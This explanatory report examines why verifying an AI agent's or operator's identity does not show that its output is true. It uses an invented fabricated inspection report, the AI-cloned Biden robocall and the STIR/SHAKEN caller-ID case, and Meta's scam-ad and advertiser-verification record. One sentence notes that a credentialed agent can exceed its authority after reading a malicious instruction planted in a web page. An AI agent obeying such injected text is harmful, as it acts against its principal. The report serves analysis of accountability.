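# Verified operators and unverified outputs: the gap in AI accountability

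## What an identity check proves and what it leaves open

AI accountability is the effort to ensure that, when an AI system causes harm, someone can find out who is responsible and make them answer for it. Businesses and individuals now hand tasks to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that browse, write, book and pay with little supervision. They also use AI to make pictures, voice recordings and reports that are then passed around. The people who receive these things often cannot tell where they came from, so many proposals begin by establishing identity. They would register agents, license the companies that run them, or attach a signature to AI output.

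The operator is the person or organisation that runs or uses an AI system. The principal is whoever the system acts for, very often the operator. The provider supplies the underlying model or tool. An output is anything the system produces, and the relying party is the person who receives it and has to decide whether to trust it.

A relying party needs several separate facts to decide whether to trust an output, and the operator's identity is only one of them.

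### Four questions about an output

Suppose an AI agent emails someone a document. The recipient could ask:

1. Who is behind it?
2. Did that person or organisation authorise the agent to send it?
3. Is this file the one they issued, with nothing changed since?
4. Is its content true?

An identity check establishes who is behind an AI system. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for federal agencies, describe three steps: work out which single real person the applicant claims to be, confirm that the passport or other evidence is genuine, and confirm that it belongs to the applicant. At the strictest level, the applicant must meet a trained official on site and give at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint. The guidelines do not cover whether that person is suitable for a benefit or service.

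An identity check can prove who someone is without proving that they took a later action. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that logging in shows control of an account, and that an automated program can log in with valid credentials just as the account's owner can. Agents that authenticate with a cryptographic key have a similar weakness. According to *Binding Agent ID* (2025), the key guarantees neither the operator's physical identity nor the integrity of the agent's code.

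An agent's identity is separate from its authority. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, argues that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether anyone should grant it. Conversely, a service can establish that an agent may do something without learning whose agent it is. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, surveyed about 80 standards, papers and industry documents and concluded that every current mechanism authenticates the "container" of an agent's identity, such as a token or certificate, and never the model, instructions or intent inside. An agent with valid credentials can therefore exceed its authority unnoticed a moment after presenting them, because it has read a malicious instruction planted in a web page or because a new version of the model behaves differently.

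The last two questions are the easiest to confuse. An output is authentic if it was made by the stated source and has not been altered since. It is faithful if it correctly represents the events or work it describes. The difference is easy to see with a paper letter, which can be in the sender's own handwriting and still contain a lie. It tends to get lost online, where "verified", "authenticated" and "trusted" all sound as though they cover both.

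### How signatures and certificates work

Agent identifiers, signed records of an image's history (Content Credentials) and the caller-ID attestations that phone companies attach to calls all rely on digital signatures. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out how these signatures work.

The signer begins with a key pair, two mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. To sign a file, the signer's software first runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short digest of fixed length. For a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest, so the digest can stand in for the file. The software then combines the digest with the private key, and the result is the signature. The recipient's software hashes the file it has received and uses the public key to test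 whether the signature fits that digest. In symbols, with M for the file, d for the private key and Q for the public key, the signer computes

S = Sign(d, Hash(M))

and the recipient checks that Verify(Q, Hash(M), S) succeeds. If someone has changed a single figure in the file on the way, the digest comes out different and the check fails. (One family of approved schemes skips the separate hashing step at the start, but the logic is the same.)

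So far the recipient knows only that the file matches a key, not whose key it is. NIST gives the example of someone who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. The signature would still verify. Without some way of tying keys to people, anyone could forge a signature by giving a false name.

A certificate ties a public key to its owner. To issue one, a certification authority, a body that the recipient's software already trusts, checks the key owner's identity and then signs a small record containing the owner's name and public key. This record is an attestation, a signed statement in which one party vouches for a fact about another. The recipient checks the authority's signature on the certificate, then uses the public key in it to check the file.

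A valid signature establishes only that the holder of a particular key signed these bytes. NIST's *Digital Signatures* describes two assurances, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The first depends on the certificate being right and the private key being secret, since a thief with the key can produce equally valid signatures. The second covers only the time after signing. If the signer fabricates a photograph and then signs it, a later check will correctly show that the photograph has not changed since it was signed.

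### An inspection that never happened

An authentic report can be false, as an invented case shows. A couple hire a home-inspection company to check a house they want to buy. The company is real and registered. A certification authority has vetted it and issued it a certificate, and the company's AI agent has a credential that traces back to the company. Nobody visits the house, because the company's owner knows that inventing a report costs less than an inspection. On the owner's instructions, the agent writes a twelve-page report with made-up moisture readings for every room, generates photographs of a dry and solid roof, signs the file and sends it.

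The couple's software checks everything it can. The certificate is current and names the company. The agent's credential traces back to the same company, which authorised the agent to write and send reports. The signature matches the file, so the document is exactly the one the company issued. All of these results are correct even though the roof leaks, because none of the checks covers the condition of the roof.

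The checks worked, but the couple needed evidence about the roof, either from another inspector or from climbing a ladder to look themselves. They already knew who the firm was, so a longer cryptographic key or a closer look at the firm's ownership would not have helped.

Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's note, lists ordinary transactions that rely on pictures instead of the original items: banks accept images of cheques, employers repay expenses based on photographs of receipts, and insurers pay for damage they have seen only in images. AI models can now fabricate all of these images. More identification would add almost nothing in such cases because the recipient already knows the sender well. The employee is on the payroll, and the claimant holds a policy.

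### Impostors, errors and lies

A false inspection report can reach the couple in three different ways, and much of the confusion about identity checks comes from treating all three as one problem.

An impostor posing as a respectable inspection company may have sent it. Identity checks are designed to catch this, and they do it well. The impostor doesn't have the company's private key, so the signature either fails verification or leads to another name. To get through, they have to steal the key, trick an authority into issuing a false certificate, or hope that the couple overlook a name with one letter changed.

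An honest company's system can also make a mistake. *AI for Home Inspectors*, an article from InspectorPro Insurance, which has a product to sell, describes an inspector who photographs cracks in a wall and asks an AI tool about them. The tool classes them as harmless surface crazing, the inspector puts that in the report, and a year later the wall starts to bow. The insurer says the inspector is liable. An identity check on the report would confirm that it came from an honest professional, but not that the cracks were harmless. Testing the tool and having a competent person look at the cracks would help.

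The company may also have meant to deceive, as in the invented case. Walker (2026) reported a small real instance in *Airbnb Host Tries To Scam Guest With An AI-Created Image*, in which a host used an AI-created picture of a disgusting toilet. A host has an account with the platform and a property at a known address, so the attempt hardly depended on anonymity.

Error and deceit can produce identical files. They differ in what the company knew and intended, and the evidence for that is outside the file, in the instructions to the agent, the diary of site visits, or perhaps an email from the owner. A company caught with an invented report has a strong incentive to blame the software. It might also claim that a thief used its key, though that is harder to believe if the company never reported a theft.

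### The padlock

The web already uses identity checks on a very large scale. For years browsers have shown a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection and a valid certificate. The simplest kind, the domain-validation certificate, ties a public key to a domain name such as example.com. In *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, Aas (2015), who headed the organisation behind the free certificate issuer Let's Encrypt, wrote that such a certificate contains no information about a site's content or who runs it.

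Fraudsters also obtained certificates. TechTarget's *DV certificates abused, but policing may not be possible* reported that Let's Encrypt had issued more than 15,000 certificates to sites with "PayPal" in the domain name, and that Vincent Lynch, an analyst at a certificate seller, judged more than 99% of those sites to be phishing operations set up to steal passwords. The certificates could all still have been accurate about who controlled each domain.

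Users often took the browser padlock to mean more than a secure connection. In *It builds trust with the customers*, three Google researchers, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, showed 1,880 American Chrome users a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. Only 11% said the padlock meant connection security and nothing else, while 51% thought it meant that entering data on the site was safe. When the padlock was shown, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% when it was removed. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues concede that people may think harder about an icon in a survey than they do while shopping, so the size of the effect in real life is uncertain. Truță (2023), in *Chrome to Drop Familiar ‘Lock’ Icon*, reported that Google planned to retire the symbol, which it feared might be helping phishers.

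Extended-validation certificates require a much stronger identity check than domain-validation certificates. The issuer verifies the legal entity behind the site, including its place of business and registration number. But the CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, the rules that certificate issuers and browser makers have agreed for these certificates, expressly disclaim any assurance that the named company obeys the law, deals honestly or is safe to do business with. The stronger check provides a more reliable name, but the couple with the leaking roof already had a reliable name.

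Aas thought certificate issuers were badly placed to police content as well, because a site can change its pages far faster than anyone can issue or revoke a certificate, and a fraudster whom one issuer turns away can go to another. Let's Encrypt did check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites until January 2019. Aas preferred to leave the job to browsers, which can warn about a particular page as the user opens it. The argument applies with some force to AI, since whoever vets an agent's operator does so once, or once a year, and the agent may send a thousand messages in a morning.

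### What a name is good for

Identity is still useful. Flanagan suggests that working out liability may be the most compelling reason to identify an agent, and the makers of the older systems had much the same purpose. The CA/Browser Forum says one use of its certificates is to help investigators, including in taking legal action against the company named. NIST wants reliable identification where someone must answer for a dangerous act, such as changing the flow of water from a dam.

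Because the company signed the report, the couple can show a court that the document, with its invented readings, came from this firm. NIST calls this property non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot easily deny the signature later. The signature is excellent evidence of who lied, though it was no evidence of the roof's condition. It identifies the company as the source only because it attaches the company's name to the report itself. If the agent had merely logged in to a portal under the company's name and left an unsigned file there, the firm could have disputed which file it was. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) makes the general point that identifying an agent is insufficient unless the identity is firmly bound to the agent's actions and the content it generates.

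Once an operator is identified, the authority can also revoke its certificate, and a platform can close its account. Exclusion is little threat to an owner who can register a new company next week for a small fee. Redress is possible only if the firm has money to pay and is within reach of a court. Above all, somebody has to discover the fabrication first. The prospect of being traced will deter some people from lying, but knowing the operator's identity helps the couple only after their ceiling has leaked.

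Traceability also has drawbacks for honest users. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If every service could link that agent to its user, the record would reveal both the illness and the job hunt. Cryptographic proofs can reduce this problem by disclosing one fact, such as that an agent may see a medical file, while keeping the user's name hidden, though *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes fitting them into existing standards and law as a significant challenge. Such a proof is probably enough for an airline selling a ticket, but not for the couple, who need someone to sue.

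## The fake Biden robocall and the caller-ID system that vouched for it

Since 2021, most American phone companies have had to sign the calls they put on the network, using the same kind of keys and certificates that secure websites. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a recorded call that sounded like President Joe Biden and urged them not to vote. The voice was an AI clone, and the caller ID showed the number of someone who knew nothing about the call. A phone company had nevertheless signed almost 4,000 of these calls at the system's highest level of trust.

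### A $150 recording and a borrowed number

Steve Kramer, a political consultant who says he has worked on campaigns in 38 states, arranged the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, later fined him. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs his weekend from emails, texts and a long interview.

At 8:57 on the Saturday morning, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI tools. The acquaintance ran it through ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software and sent back two versions at 10:13, for $150. Kramer had included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, because he thought it would get people's attention. The recording told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", which falsely implied that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November.

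Kramer also needed a number to display as the caller ID. He searched federal election filings for the committee that was asking Democrats to write in Biden's name on the primary ballot, and took the mobile number of its treasurer, a former chair of the state party. He told investigators that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a call from a New Hampshire number. The recording also told people to call this number if they wanted no further calls, so the treasurer spent dinner that evening answering calls from confused strangers.

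Three companies helped carry Kramer's calls to voters. He hired Voice Broadcasting Corp., which plays recorded messages to lists of people. Voice Broadcasting used equipment from Life Corp., a firm under the same ownership, and Life passed calls to Lingo Telecom, which put them onto the public network. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls, of which Lingo originated 3,978.

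### How a phone company signs a call

Caller ID is easy to fake because the caller's equipment can supply the number the recipient sees. Some substitution is legitimate, as when a business displays its main number instead of an employee's number. Substituting a number to deceive is called spoofing.

The industry's defence against spoofing has the strained name STIR/SHAKEN, short for Secure Telephone Identity Revisited and Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs. It runs on internet-based phone networks, and the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), the document that charged Lingo with breaking the rules, describes the procedure:

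1. A customer places a call and supplies the number it wants displayed.
2. The originating provider, the first phone company to handle the call, chooses an attestation level (A, B or C) according to what it knows about the customer and the number.
3. It writes a small token containing its own name, the calling number and the level, signs the token and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
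4. Any companies in between pass the token along.
5. The recipient's phone company checks the originating provider's signature. It can then feed the level, along with other data, into the software that decides whether to block the call or label it as probable spam.

The three levels correspond to what the originating provider can vouch for.

| Level | Provider put the call on the network | Provider can identify its customer | Provider has verified the customer's link to the number |
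|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | Not vouched for | No | No |

Calls from abroad typically get Level C, since the signing company has no relationship with the caller. Companies also use C when they cannot meet the conditions for A or B.

Two features of this design mattered in New Hampshire. First, the certificates identify phone companies, so a valid signature shows the recipient's carrier which company vouched for the call, but that company decides how carefully to check. Second, the "customer" is whoever buys service from the signing company. Lingo's customer was Life, two firms away from Kramer, and the rules for an A did not require Lingo to know about him.

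### The form Life ticked in 2021

Lingo signed all 3,978 calls at level A, though only two of the three conditions were met. Lingo did put the calls on the network, and it knew its customer. According to the consent decree in the FCC's *Order* (2024), the settlement that closed the case, Lingo had researched Life in the past and had carried its traffic for 16 years. The third condition was not met because neither Life nor Kramer had any connection with the treasurer's number.

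Lingo's evidence for the third condition was a one-page form dated 2 July 2021. Lingo had drafted it, and Life had ticked a box certifying that it would identify its own customers and had "a verified association with the telephone number used for the call". The form listed no specific numbers and covered any number Life might later send through Lingo's system, including the treasurer's two and a half years later.

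Lingo gave the FCC two explanations. In February 2024 it wrote that its switch had "inadvertently" signed Life's calls at level A, and in March that its contract with Life had verified who owned the number. The FCC never established which was accurate. The second is more troubling because it would mean that the system had worked as Lingo intended. The FCC alleged in its charges that Lingo had relied on the form alone. The later consent decree adds the past research and the 16 years of traffic, which are reasons to think Life was a real and familiar business but are irrelevant to who owned the number.

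Lingo did have a defence, because the industry standard behind STIR/SHAKEN lists a business agreement among the ways a provider may satisfy itself that a customer can use a number, and leaves the final judgement to each provider's policy. Commissioner Brendan Carr, who supported the charges against Lingo only with reservations, warned the FCC against inventing new duties while punishing someone for breaching them. The FCC answered that a blanket promise with no evidence about any actual number verifies nothing. That seems right on these facts, but two years later the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) attributed improper attestations mainly to a lack of specificity about which practices the rules allow. A careless company could have read the old wording and believed that a form like Lingo's was enough, though a careful one could have known it was flimsy.

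The FCC also claimed that proper know-your-customer checks would probably have exposed the hoax. That is doubtful if "know your customer" has its usual meaning. Under the settlement, Lingo must now collect a corporate customer's legal name, proof of good standing, physical address and line of business, and must confirm that no court or regulator has ruled against the customer over robocalls. An established company such as Life could probably have produced most of that within a day. A different clause would have made a difference in New Hampshire, because it lets Lingo give an A only where it supplied the calling number itself. Under that rule, Kramer's calls would have gone out at B or lower.

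It is unclear whether a B would have stopped the calls. The FCC argued that the A level made carriers less likely to block or flag them, and Starks (2024) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* that Lingo's signature had "smoothed the way" to thousands of voters. Both claims are plausible, since carriers use the level in their filters. But the FCC did not estimate how many calls carriers would have caught at a lower level, and a B is far from enough to get a call blocked.

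### If Kramer had called from his own number

If Kramer had bought a phone line from Lingo in his own name and played the same recording over it, Lingo would have put the calls on the network, known who he was and supplied the number itself. It would therefore have correctly signed every call at level A, and voters would still have heard the same fake recording of Biden.

No improvement in Lingo's checks would change this, because the token travels in the message that sets up the call. Lingo would have signed it before anyone picked up and the recording began to play. In the invented house inspection, the A level corresponds to the letterhead and the voice to the roof.

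The FCC's own cases would have failed too. Lingo's attestations would have been accurate. The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids sending misleading or inaccurate caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, and it acknowledged that a violation does not depend on the content of the call. The fake voice was evidence of Kramer's intent, but the offence was the caller ID he sent. As an out-of-state consultant, he would still have needed to show an out-of-state number, which fewer people would have answered, because the FCC treated even the New Hampshire area code as misleading.

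Other laws would still have applied. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and on 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the calls, the FCC confirmed that this includes AI-generated voices. The FCC accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of violating that Act, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024), a law-firm note. New Hampshire's prosecutors used state election law.

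Reliable attestation might still have deterred Kramer, because he wanted to stay hidden and it would have made it harder to hide behind someone else's number. When the story broke, he texted the acquaintance a news link with the message "shhhhhhh", and according to the acquaintance, Kramer said that nobody could trace the call because it was spoofed. He might not have made the calls under his own name. Once found, however, he told investigators that he believed in what he had done and did not care what others thought.

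### Seventeen days to a name, and what followed

He was wrong about tracing, which works even when the number on the screen is false because it relies on phone companies' own records. An industry body, the Industry Traceback Group, follows suspicious calls backwards by asking each company which company handed it the call. By 31 January the group had told the FCC that Lingo originated many of the calls and had received them from Life. On 7 February, seventeen days after the calls, Life answered a subpoena and named Kramer as the client. The acquaintance went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted his part three days later, saying he had wanted to provoke rules on AI.

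The FCC moved against Lingo first. On 6 February it ordered the company to stop carrying illegal robocalls and told all other American carriers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo had not dealt with the problem within 48 hours. In May it proposed a $2 million fine, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls its staff had individually verified. The legal maximum was $24,496 per call. Shortly before that announcement, Lingo disclosed that it had given A levels to 13,235 calls from Life showing the treasurer's number, more than the 9,581 in Life's own account. The FCC had no time to check the new figure and left it out. In August Lingo settled for $1 million, payable in four instalments over a year.

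The FCC calculated Kramer's fine at the same $1,000 per call for 3,000 verified calls, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. He acknowledged receiving the charges by email but never answered them, and in September 2024 the FCC imposed the full $6 million. The FCC cannot collect such a fine itself, so the Justice Department has to sue for it.

New Hampshire had meanwhile charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate. His lawyers did not dispute that he had arranged the calls. They argued that the primary was a straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned, that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary, and that the recording never gave his name. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Juries do not publish their reasons, so it is not known which argument persuaded this one.

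The League of Women Voters and several voters also sued in federal court. Kramer did not defend the case. In November 2025 the court entered a default judgment ordering him to pay $22,500 to three voters, but he said he would not pay.

This record is discouraging for anyone who hopes that identifying the operator will lead to accountability. Investigators had Kramer's name in under three weeks, along with his emails, his script and eventually a recorded confession. But the money came from Lingo, which agreed to pay $1 million although it had neither written the message nor known about it. The FCC had leverage over Lingo because the company had a business to protect and needed other carriers to accept its calls. It had much less leverage over Kramer, who ignored its letters. A later section covers when the law holds principals, carriers and toolmakers responsible for a deceptive output.

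### How much an A level predicts

One bad customer form does not show that attestation is useless. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports how attestation levels relate to robocalls in general, using data from hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus products. TransNexus sells call-signing and robocall-blocking software, so it has an interest in the subject, and its customers are not a random sample of the network. In August 2026, robocalls made up 3.2% of the calls these phone companies received from others.

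Converting each percentage to odds, the number of robocalls for every other call, makes the levels easier to compare. If p is the share of robocalls, the odds are p / (1 − p). The odds are 0.032 / 0.968, or about 0.033, for all calls and 0.016 / 0.984, or about 0.016, for A-level calls.

| Calls | Share that are robocalls | Odds | Odds relative to all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2% | 0.033 | 1 |
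| A level | 1.6% | 0.016 | 0.49 |
| B level | 3.8% | 0.040 | 1.2 |
| C level | 7.8% | 0.085 | 2.6 |

An A level therefore roughly halves the odds that a call is a robocall. This is weak evidence on its own, but a spam filter should use it alongside other signals. A B-level call is slightly more likely to be a robocall than a random call is, even though the company that signed it can identify its customer.

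The levels also look less helpful when one counts calls. TransNexus found that 33.8% of calls arrived with an A, 8.0% with a C, and 45.2% with no signature. Out of 10,000 calls, about 3,380 have an A, including some 54 robocalls, and about 800 have a C, including some 62 robocalls. A carrier that accepted every call with an A and blocked every call with a C would let in nearly as many robocalls with an A as it blocked with a C. It would also block more than 700 calls that were not robocalls.

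TransNexus ranked signers by the share of their signed calls that were robocalls. The ten worst gave an A, the highest level, to 71% of the calls they signed. Of all the calls in the August data that came with any level, about 71% also had an A. A carrier therefore cannot pick out the worst signers by the level they choose.

The FCC's 2026 notice has more figures, though they come from companies and trade groups that wrote to the regulator, not from its own measurements. Numeracle, a firm that sells caller-identity services, reported that 48% of illegal calls had an A. The American Bankers Association studied 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. Transaction Network Services, another vendor, looked at calls showing invalid numbers, which no customer can have a right to use. Some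 of the largest carriers had given an A to around 8% of theirs, and smaller carriers to 57%.

Numeracle's 48% is the share of illegal calls that had an A, while TransNexus's 1.6% is the share of A-level calls that were robocalls. Both figures can be right because A's are so common that even a low rate of abuse adds up to many robocalls. By TransNexus's numbers, about 39% of the robocalls that came with a level had an A.

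These studies all measure automated calling, illegality or spoofing rather than truthfulness. A robocall can be an honest reminder from a dentist, and a swindler can dial by hand from a number they are entitled to use. No one in this debate has tried to measure how often A-level calls are truthful, and phone companies would be poorly placed to do it because they don't listen to the calls.

### The FCC's proposals

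The FCC has responded with three sets of proposals. In *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls*, adopted in October 2025, the FCC acknowledges that call authentication can reveal a faked number but often does not tell people who is calling. It therefore proposes that whenever a phone shows its owner that a call has an A level, the carrier must also deliver a verified caller name.

This might have helped in New Hampshire, because part of Kramer's lie concerned who was speaking. A voter who heard Biden's voice while the screen showed a robocalling company's name would have had a reason to hang up. The name would not have corrected the false suggestion that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November. It would also have been only as reliable as the check behind it, and Lingo's check on its customer would have identified Life Corp.

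In April 2026 the FCC asked for comment on a second set of rules, which would specify what originating companies must find out about new and renewing customers. A third set, which followed in May, would require carriers to collect and verify information about the companies that send them calls, monitor that traffic and, according to the FCC's announcement (2026), refuse service where the evidence shows a bad actor. Suppliers of call data had told the FCC that the worst offenders are few, and by one analysis 25 carriers accounted for 80% of illegal calls.

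The May proposal would also write the three attestation levels into federal rules and close the gap that Lingo used. A signing company could no longer give a call an A based on a general promise that the customer will use only numbers it is entitled to. The company would need to have assigned the number itself or, in some cases, to hold a delegate certificate. This is a cryptographic credential in which the company that assigned the number confirms who may use it. The FCC asked whether an agreement listing specific numbers should also count. The proposal would forbid companies to sell higher attestation levels as an extra.

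These proposals are sensible fixes to the third condition for an A, and would make the attestation level a better guide to who may use a number. Kramer would still pass every check if he called from his own line. None of the three sets of proposals was binding when the FCC issued the last one in May 2026, and the duties to vet other carriers would take effect no sooner than twelve months after the FCC published a final version.

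The FCC has been more decisive about access to the phone network than about the recordings themselves. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the FCC voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from obtaining American phone numbers directly. In October, it was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those that use AI-generated voices, according to *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Scripps News, 2026).

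## Scam advertisements and the verification of advertisers

Facebook, Google and other advertising platforms can check the advertiser and also inspect the advertisement before anyone sees it. Phone companies can vouch only for the caller, because they don't listen to the calls they carry. Several governments now require advertising platforms to verify their advertisers' identities, and these requirements have produced some of the strongest evidence that identity checks reduce deception.

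Much of that evidence comes from internal documents of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Two Reuters journalists published a series based on the documents in late 2025. The series won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles. Meta told Reuters that the documents give a selective and distorted picture of its work against fraud.

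### What an advertiser has to show

When Reuters published the series, buying most ads on Meta's platforms required only a user account. Anyone could open one with an email address or phone number and a name and birthdate of their choosing. If Meta banned the account, its owner could open another.

To be verified, an advertiser must submit documents instead of just typing in a name. For an American organisation, Google's *Document requirements for advertiser verification* lists a registration document, such as a certificate of incorporation or a letter from the tax authority, and photo ID for a representative who administers the advertising account or the payments profile. The details must match the payments profile exactly, which ties the documents to whoever is paying. Google then shows some of the information with the ads and in a public archive.

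Meta distinguishes the payer of an ad from its beneficiary, who may differ if an agency pays for a client's campaign. *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (Hyde-Carter, 2025) describes how Meta notifies the advertisers it considers risky, gives them up to seven days to verify both parties, and displays both names under "Ad info". Advertisers who miss the deadline cannot reach users in Thailand.

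Meta (2025) told advertisers of securities in India to supply their registration with the market regulator, or to verify their identity another way if they are exempt. A scammer who used a genuine passport to prove their identity would still need a registration, whether their own or stolen.

Elsewhere, Meta decides for itself which advertisers must verify. Meta (2026) says this may depend on where the ads run, whether the advertiser has broken rules before and whether scammers favour that type of ad. Verified advertisers brought in 70% of its ad revenue in March 2026, and Meta aims for 90% by the end of the year, leaving out low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. Meta could meet this revenue target and still have many unverified throwaway accounts, because each may spend very little before Meta closes it.

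### How Meta reviews the ad itself

Reviewing an advertisement is separate from verifying the advertiser. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, software does most of the reviewing. It checks an ad's images, video, text, targeting and linked web page against Meta's rules before the ad runs, usually within 24 hours, and may check the ad again once it is live. Meta warns that the process can miss violations.

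Some scams do not break Meta's rules. Reuters reported that in autumn 2024, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at the country's users, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% violated its policies. The others included promotions for fake concert tickets and an improbable 80% discount on a designer brand. Staff wrote that these broke the spirit of the policy but not the letter.

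Meta's systems also estimate how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the company banned advertisers only when the systems were at least 95% certain. If the estimates are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% are fraudsters, and Meta bans none of them. Instead, it charges them more by requiring suspected scammers to pay a "penalty bid" to win auctions for ad space. Meta said that this makes suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in its tests scam reports fell and ad revenue dipped slightly.

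A high threshold for bans protects honest businesses from mistaken ones, but Meta also kept selling ads to customers it thought were probably scammers. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, according to a 2024 document, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes. Meta already had evidence against these advertisers when it decided to keep selling to them, so verifying their identities would not have changed that decision.

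### The money at stake

Late in 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The category includes illegal casinos and prohibited medical products, so the figure for scams alone is lower. Staff estimated that "higher risk" scam ads, the ones with clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year and were shown 15 billion times a day.

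Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that the true figure was lower because many of the ads were legitimate, but he declined to give an updated one. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta has since reported removing more than 159 million scam ads in 2025. That total is not comparable with the figure of 15 billion a day, which includes every time someone saw an ad.

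Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8%. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, a 4.8% loss is nearly $8 billion, about four times the cost of verification. They thought they could introduce verification in any country in under six weeks. They also wrote that know-your-customer rules are "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks".

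According to the documents, Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone disputed that the company had tried to stall regulators, and said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside more powerful tools.

### Fake endorsements in Japan

Scam ads often show a famous person recommending an investment. In 2024 a flood of scam ads in Japan included celebrity endorsements that scammers had made with AI. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its ads, to see how bad the problem was. Meta feared the regulators would make it verify all advertisers.

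Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. By the end they went four days without finding any. A legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not require advertisers to be verified. Stone said the deletions were not misleading, because ads deleted from the library also disappear from the platforms. That is true of the ads Meta found, but the searches did not cover scams that used other keywords or celebrities. Staff described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists.

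Identity checks do little to stop fake endorsements. A viewer who opened "Ad info" would learn which company paid for the video, but not whether the celebrity had endorsed it. According to *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI* (Rodriguez, 2025), Google acted against the same kind of ad through its content rules, changing its misrepresentation policy so that it could suspend advertisers who promoted scams with AI-generated impersonations of public figures. It permanently suspended more than 700,000 accounts, and reports of these ads fell by 90%. A fall of that size is hard to dismiss, although reports are an imperfect measure because people don't report fakes that convince them.

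### Compulsory verification in Taiwan

In 2023, Taiwan ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time and then failed to satisfy the regulators. In 2024, they extended the requirement to all advertisers and told Meta to expect a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply.

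Under the draft rules that Global Compliance News (2024) summarised, a platform must publish an individual advertiser's legal name and home area, or a company's name and registered area. The platform must recheck this information at least four times a year.

In its own tests, Meta found that compulsory verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it, which included Taiwan and Singapore. The official Taiwanese figures are far more dramatic. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs scans online advertising for likely scams, and counted these totals:

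| Ads detected per week | Peak in 2024 | Average in June 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk financial and investment ads | 77,484 | about 388 | 99.5% |
| Ads impersonating someone | 38,139 | about 670 | 98.2% |

Verification probably accounts for only a small part of these falls. Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms, opened a portal where citizens can report scams, and can fine platforms that leave a reported ad up for more than 24 hours. The ministry's 99.5% and Meta's 29% don't measure quite the same thing, because the ministry compares the worst week of 2024 with an average month, which exaggerates the fall, and Meta measured only the immediate effect. If they did, verification would have reduced 100 ads to 71, and everything else would have reduced those 71 to less than one. Meta's tests come much closer to isolating the effect of verification, and 29%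 was the top of their range.

Compliance was also patchy. Focus Taiwan's *Meta fined NT$15 million for lack of transparency about advertisers* (2025) reported a fine of about $513,000 for 23 cases of incomplete information. Two months later, Taipei Times (2025) reported another fine, of NT$2.5 million, for 1,763 infractions. Of these, 1,686 involved missing information about advertisers and only 77 involved slow removal. Some scams may therefore have survived the new law because Meta applied the check badly.

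### Where the blocked ads went

Many scammers advertise in several countries at once and let Meta's software allocate their budget among them. When Taiwan's rules blocked an unverified advertiser, the software showed the same ads more often in other countries, and Meta recovered much of its lost revenue. Meta staff wrote in a March 2025 document that the revenue had been "rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move too. According to another analysis, cited in the version of the story republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta would mostly be relocating scams unless it enforced verification globally.

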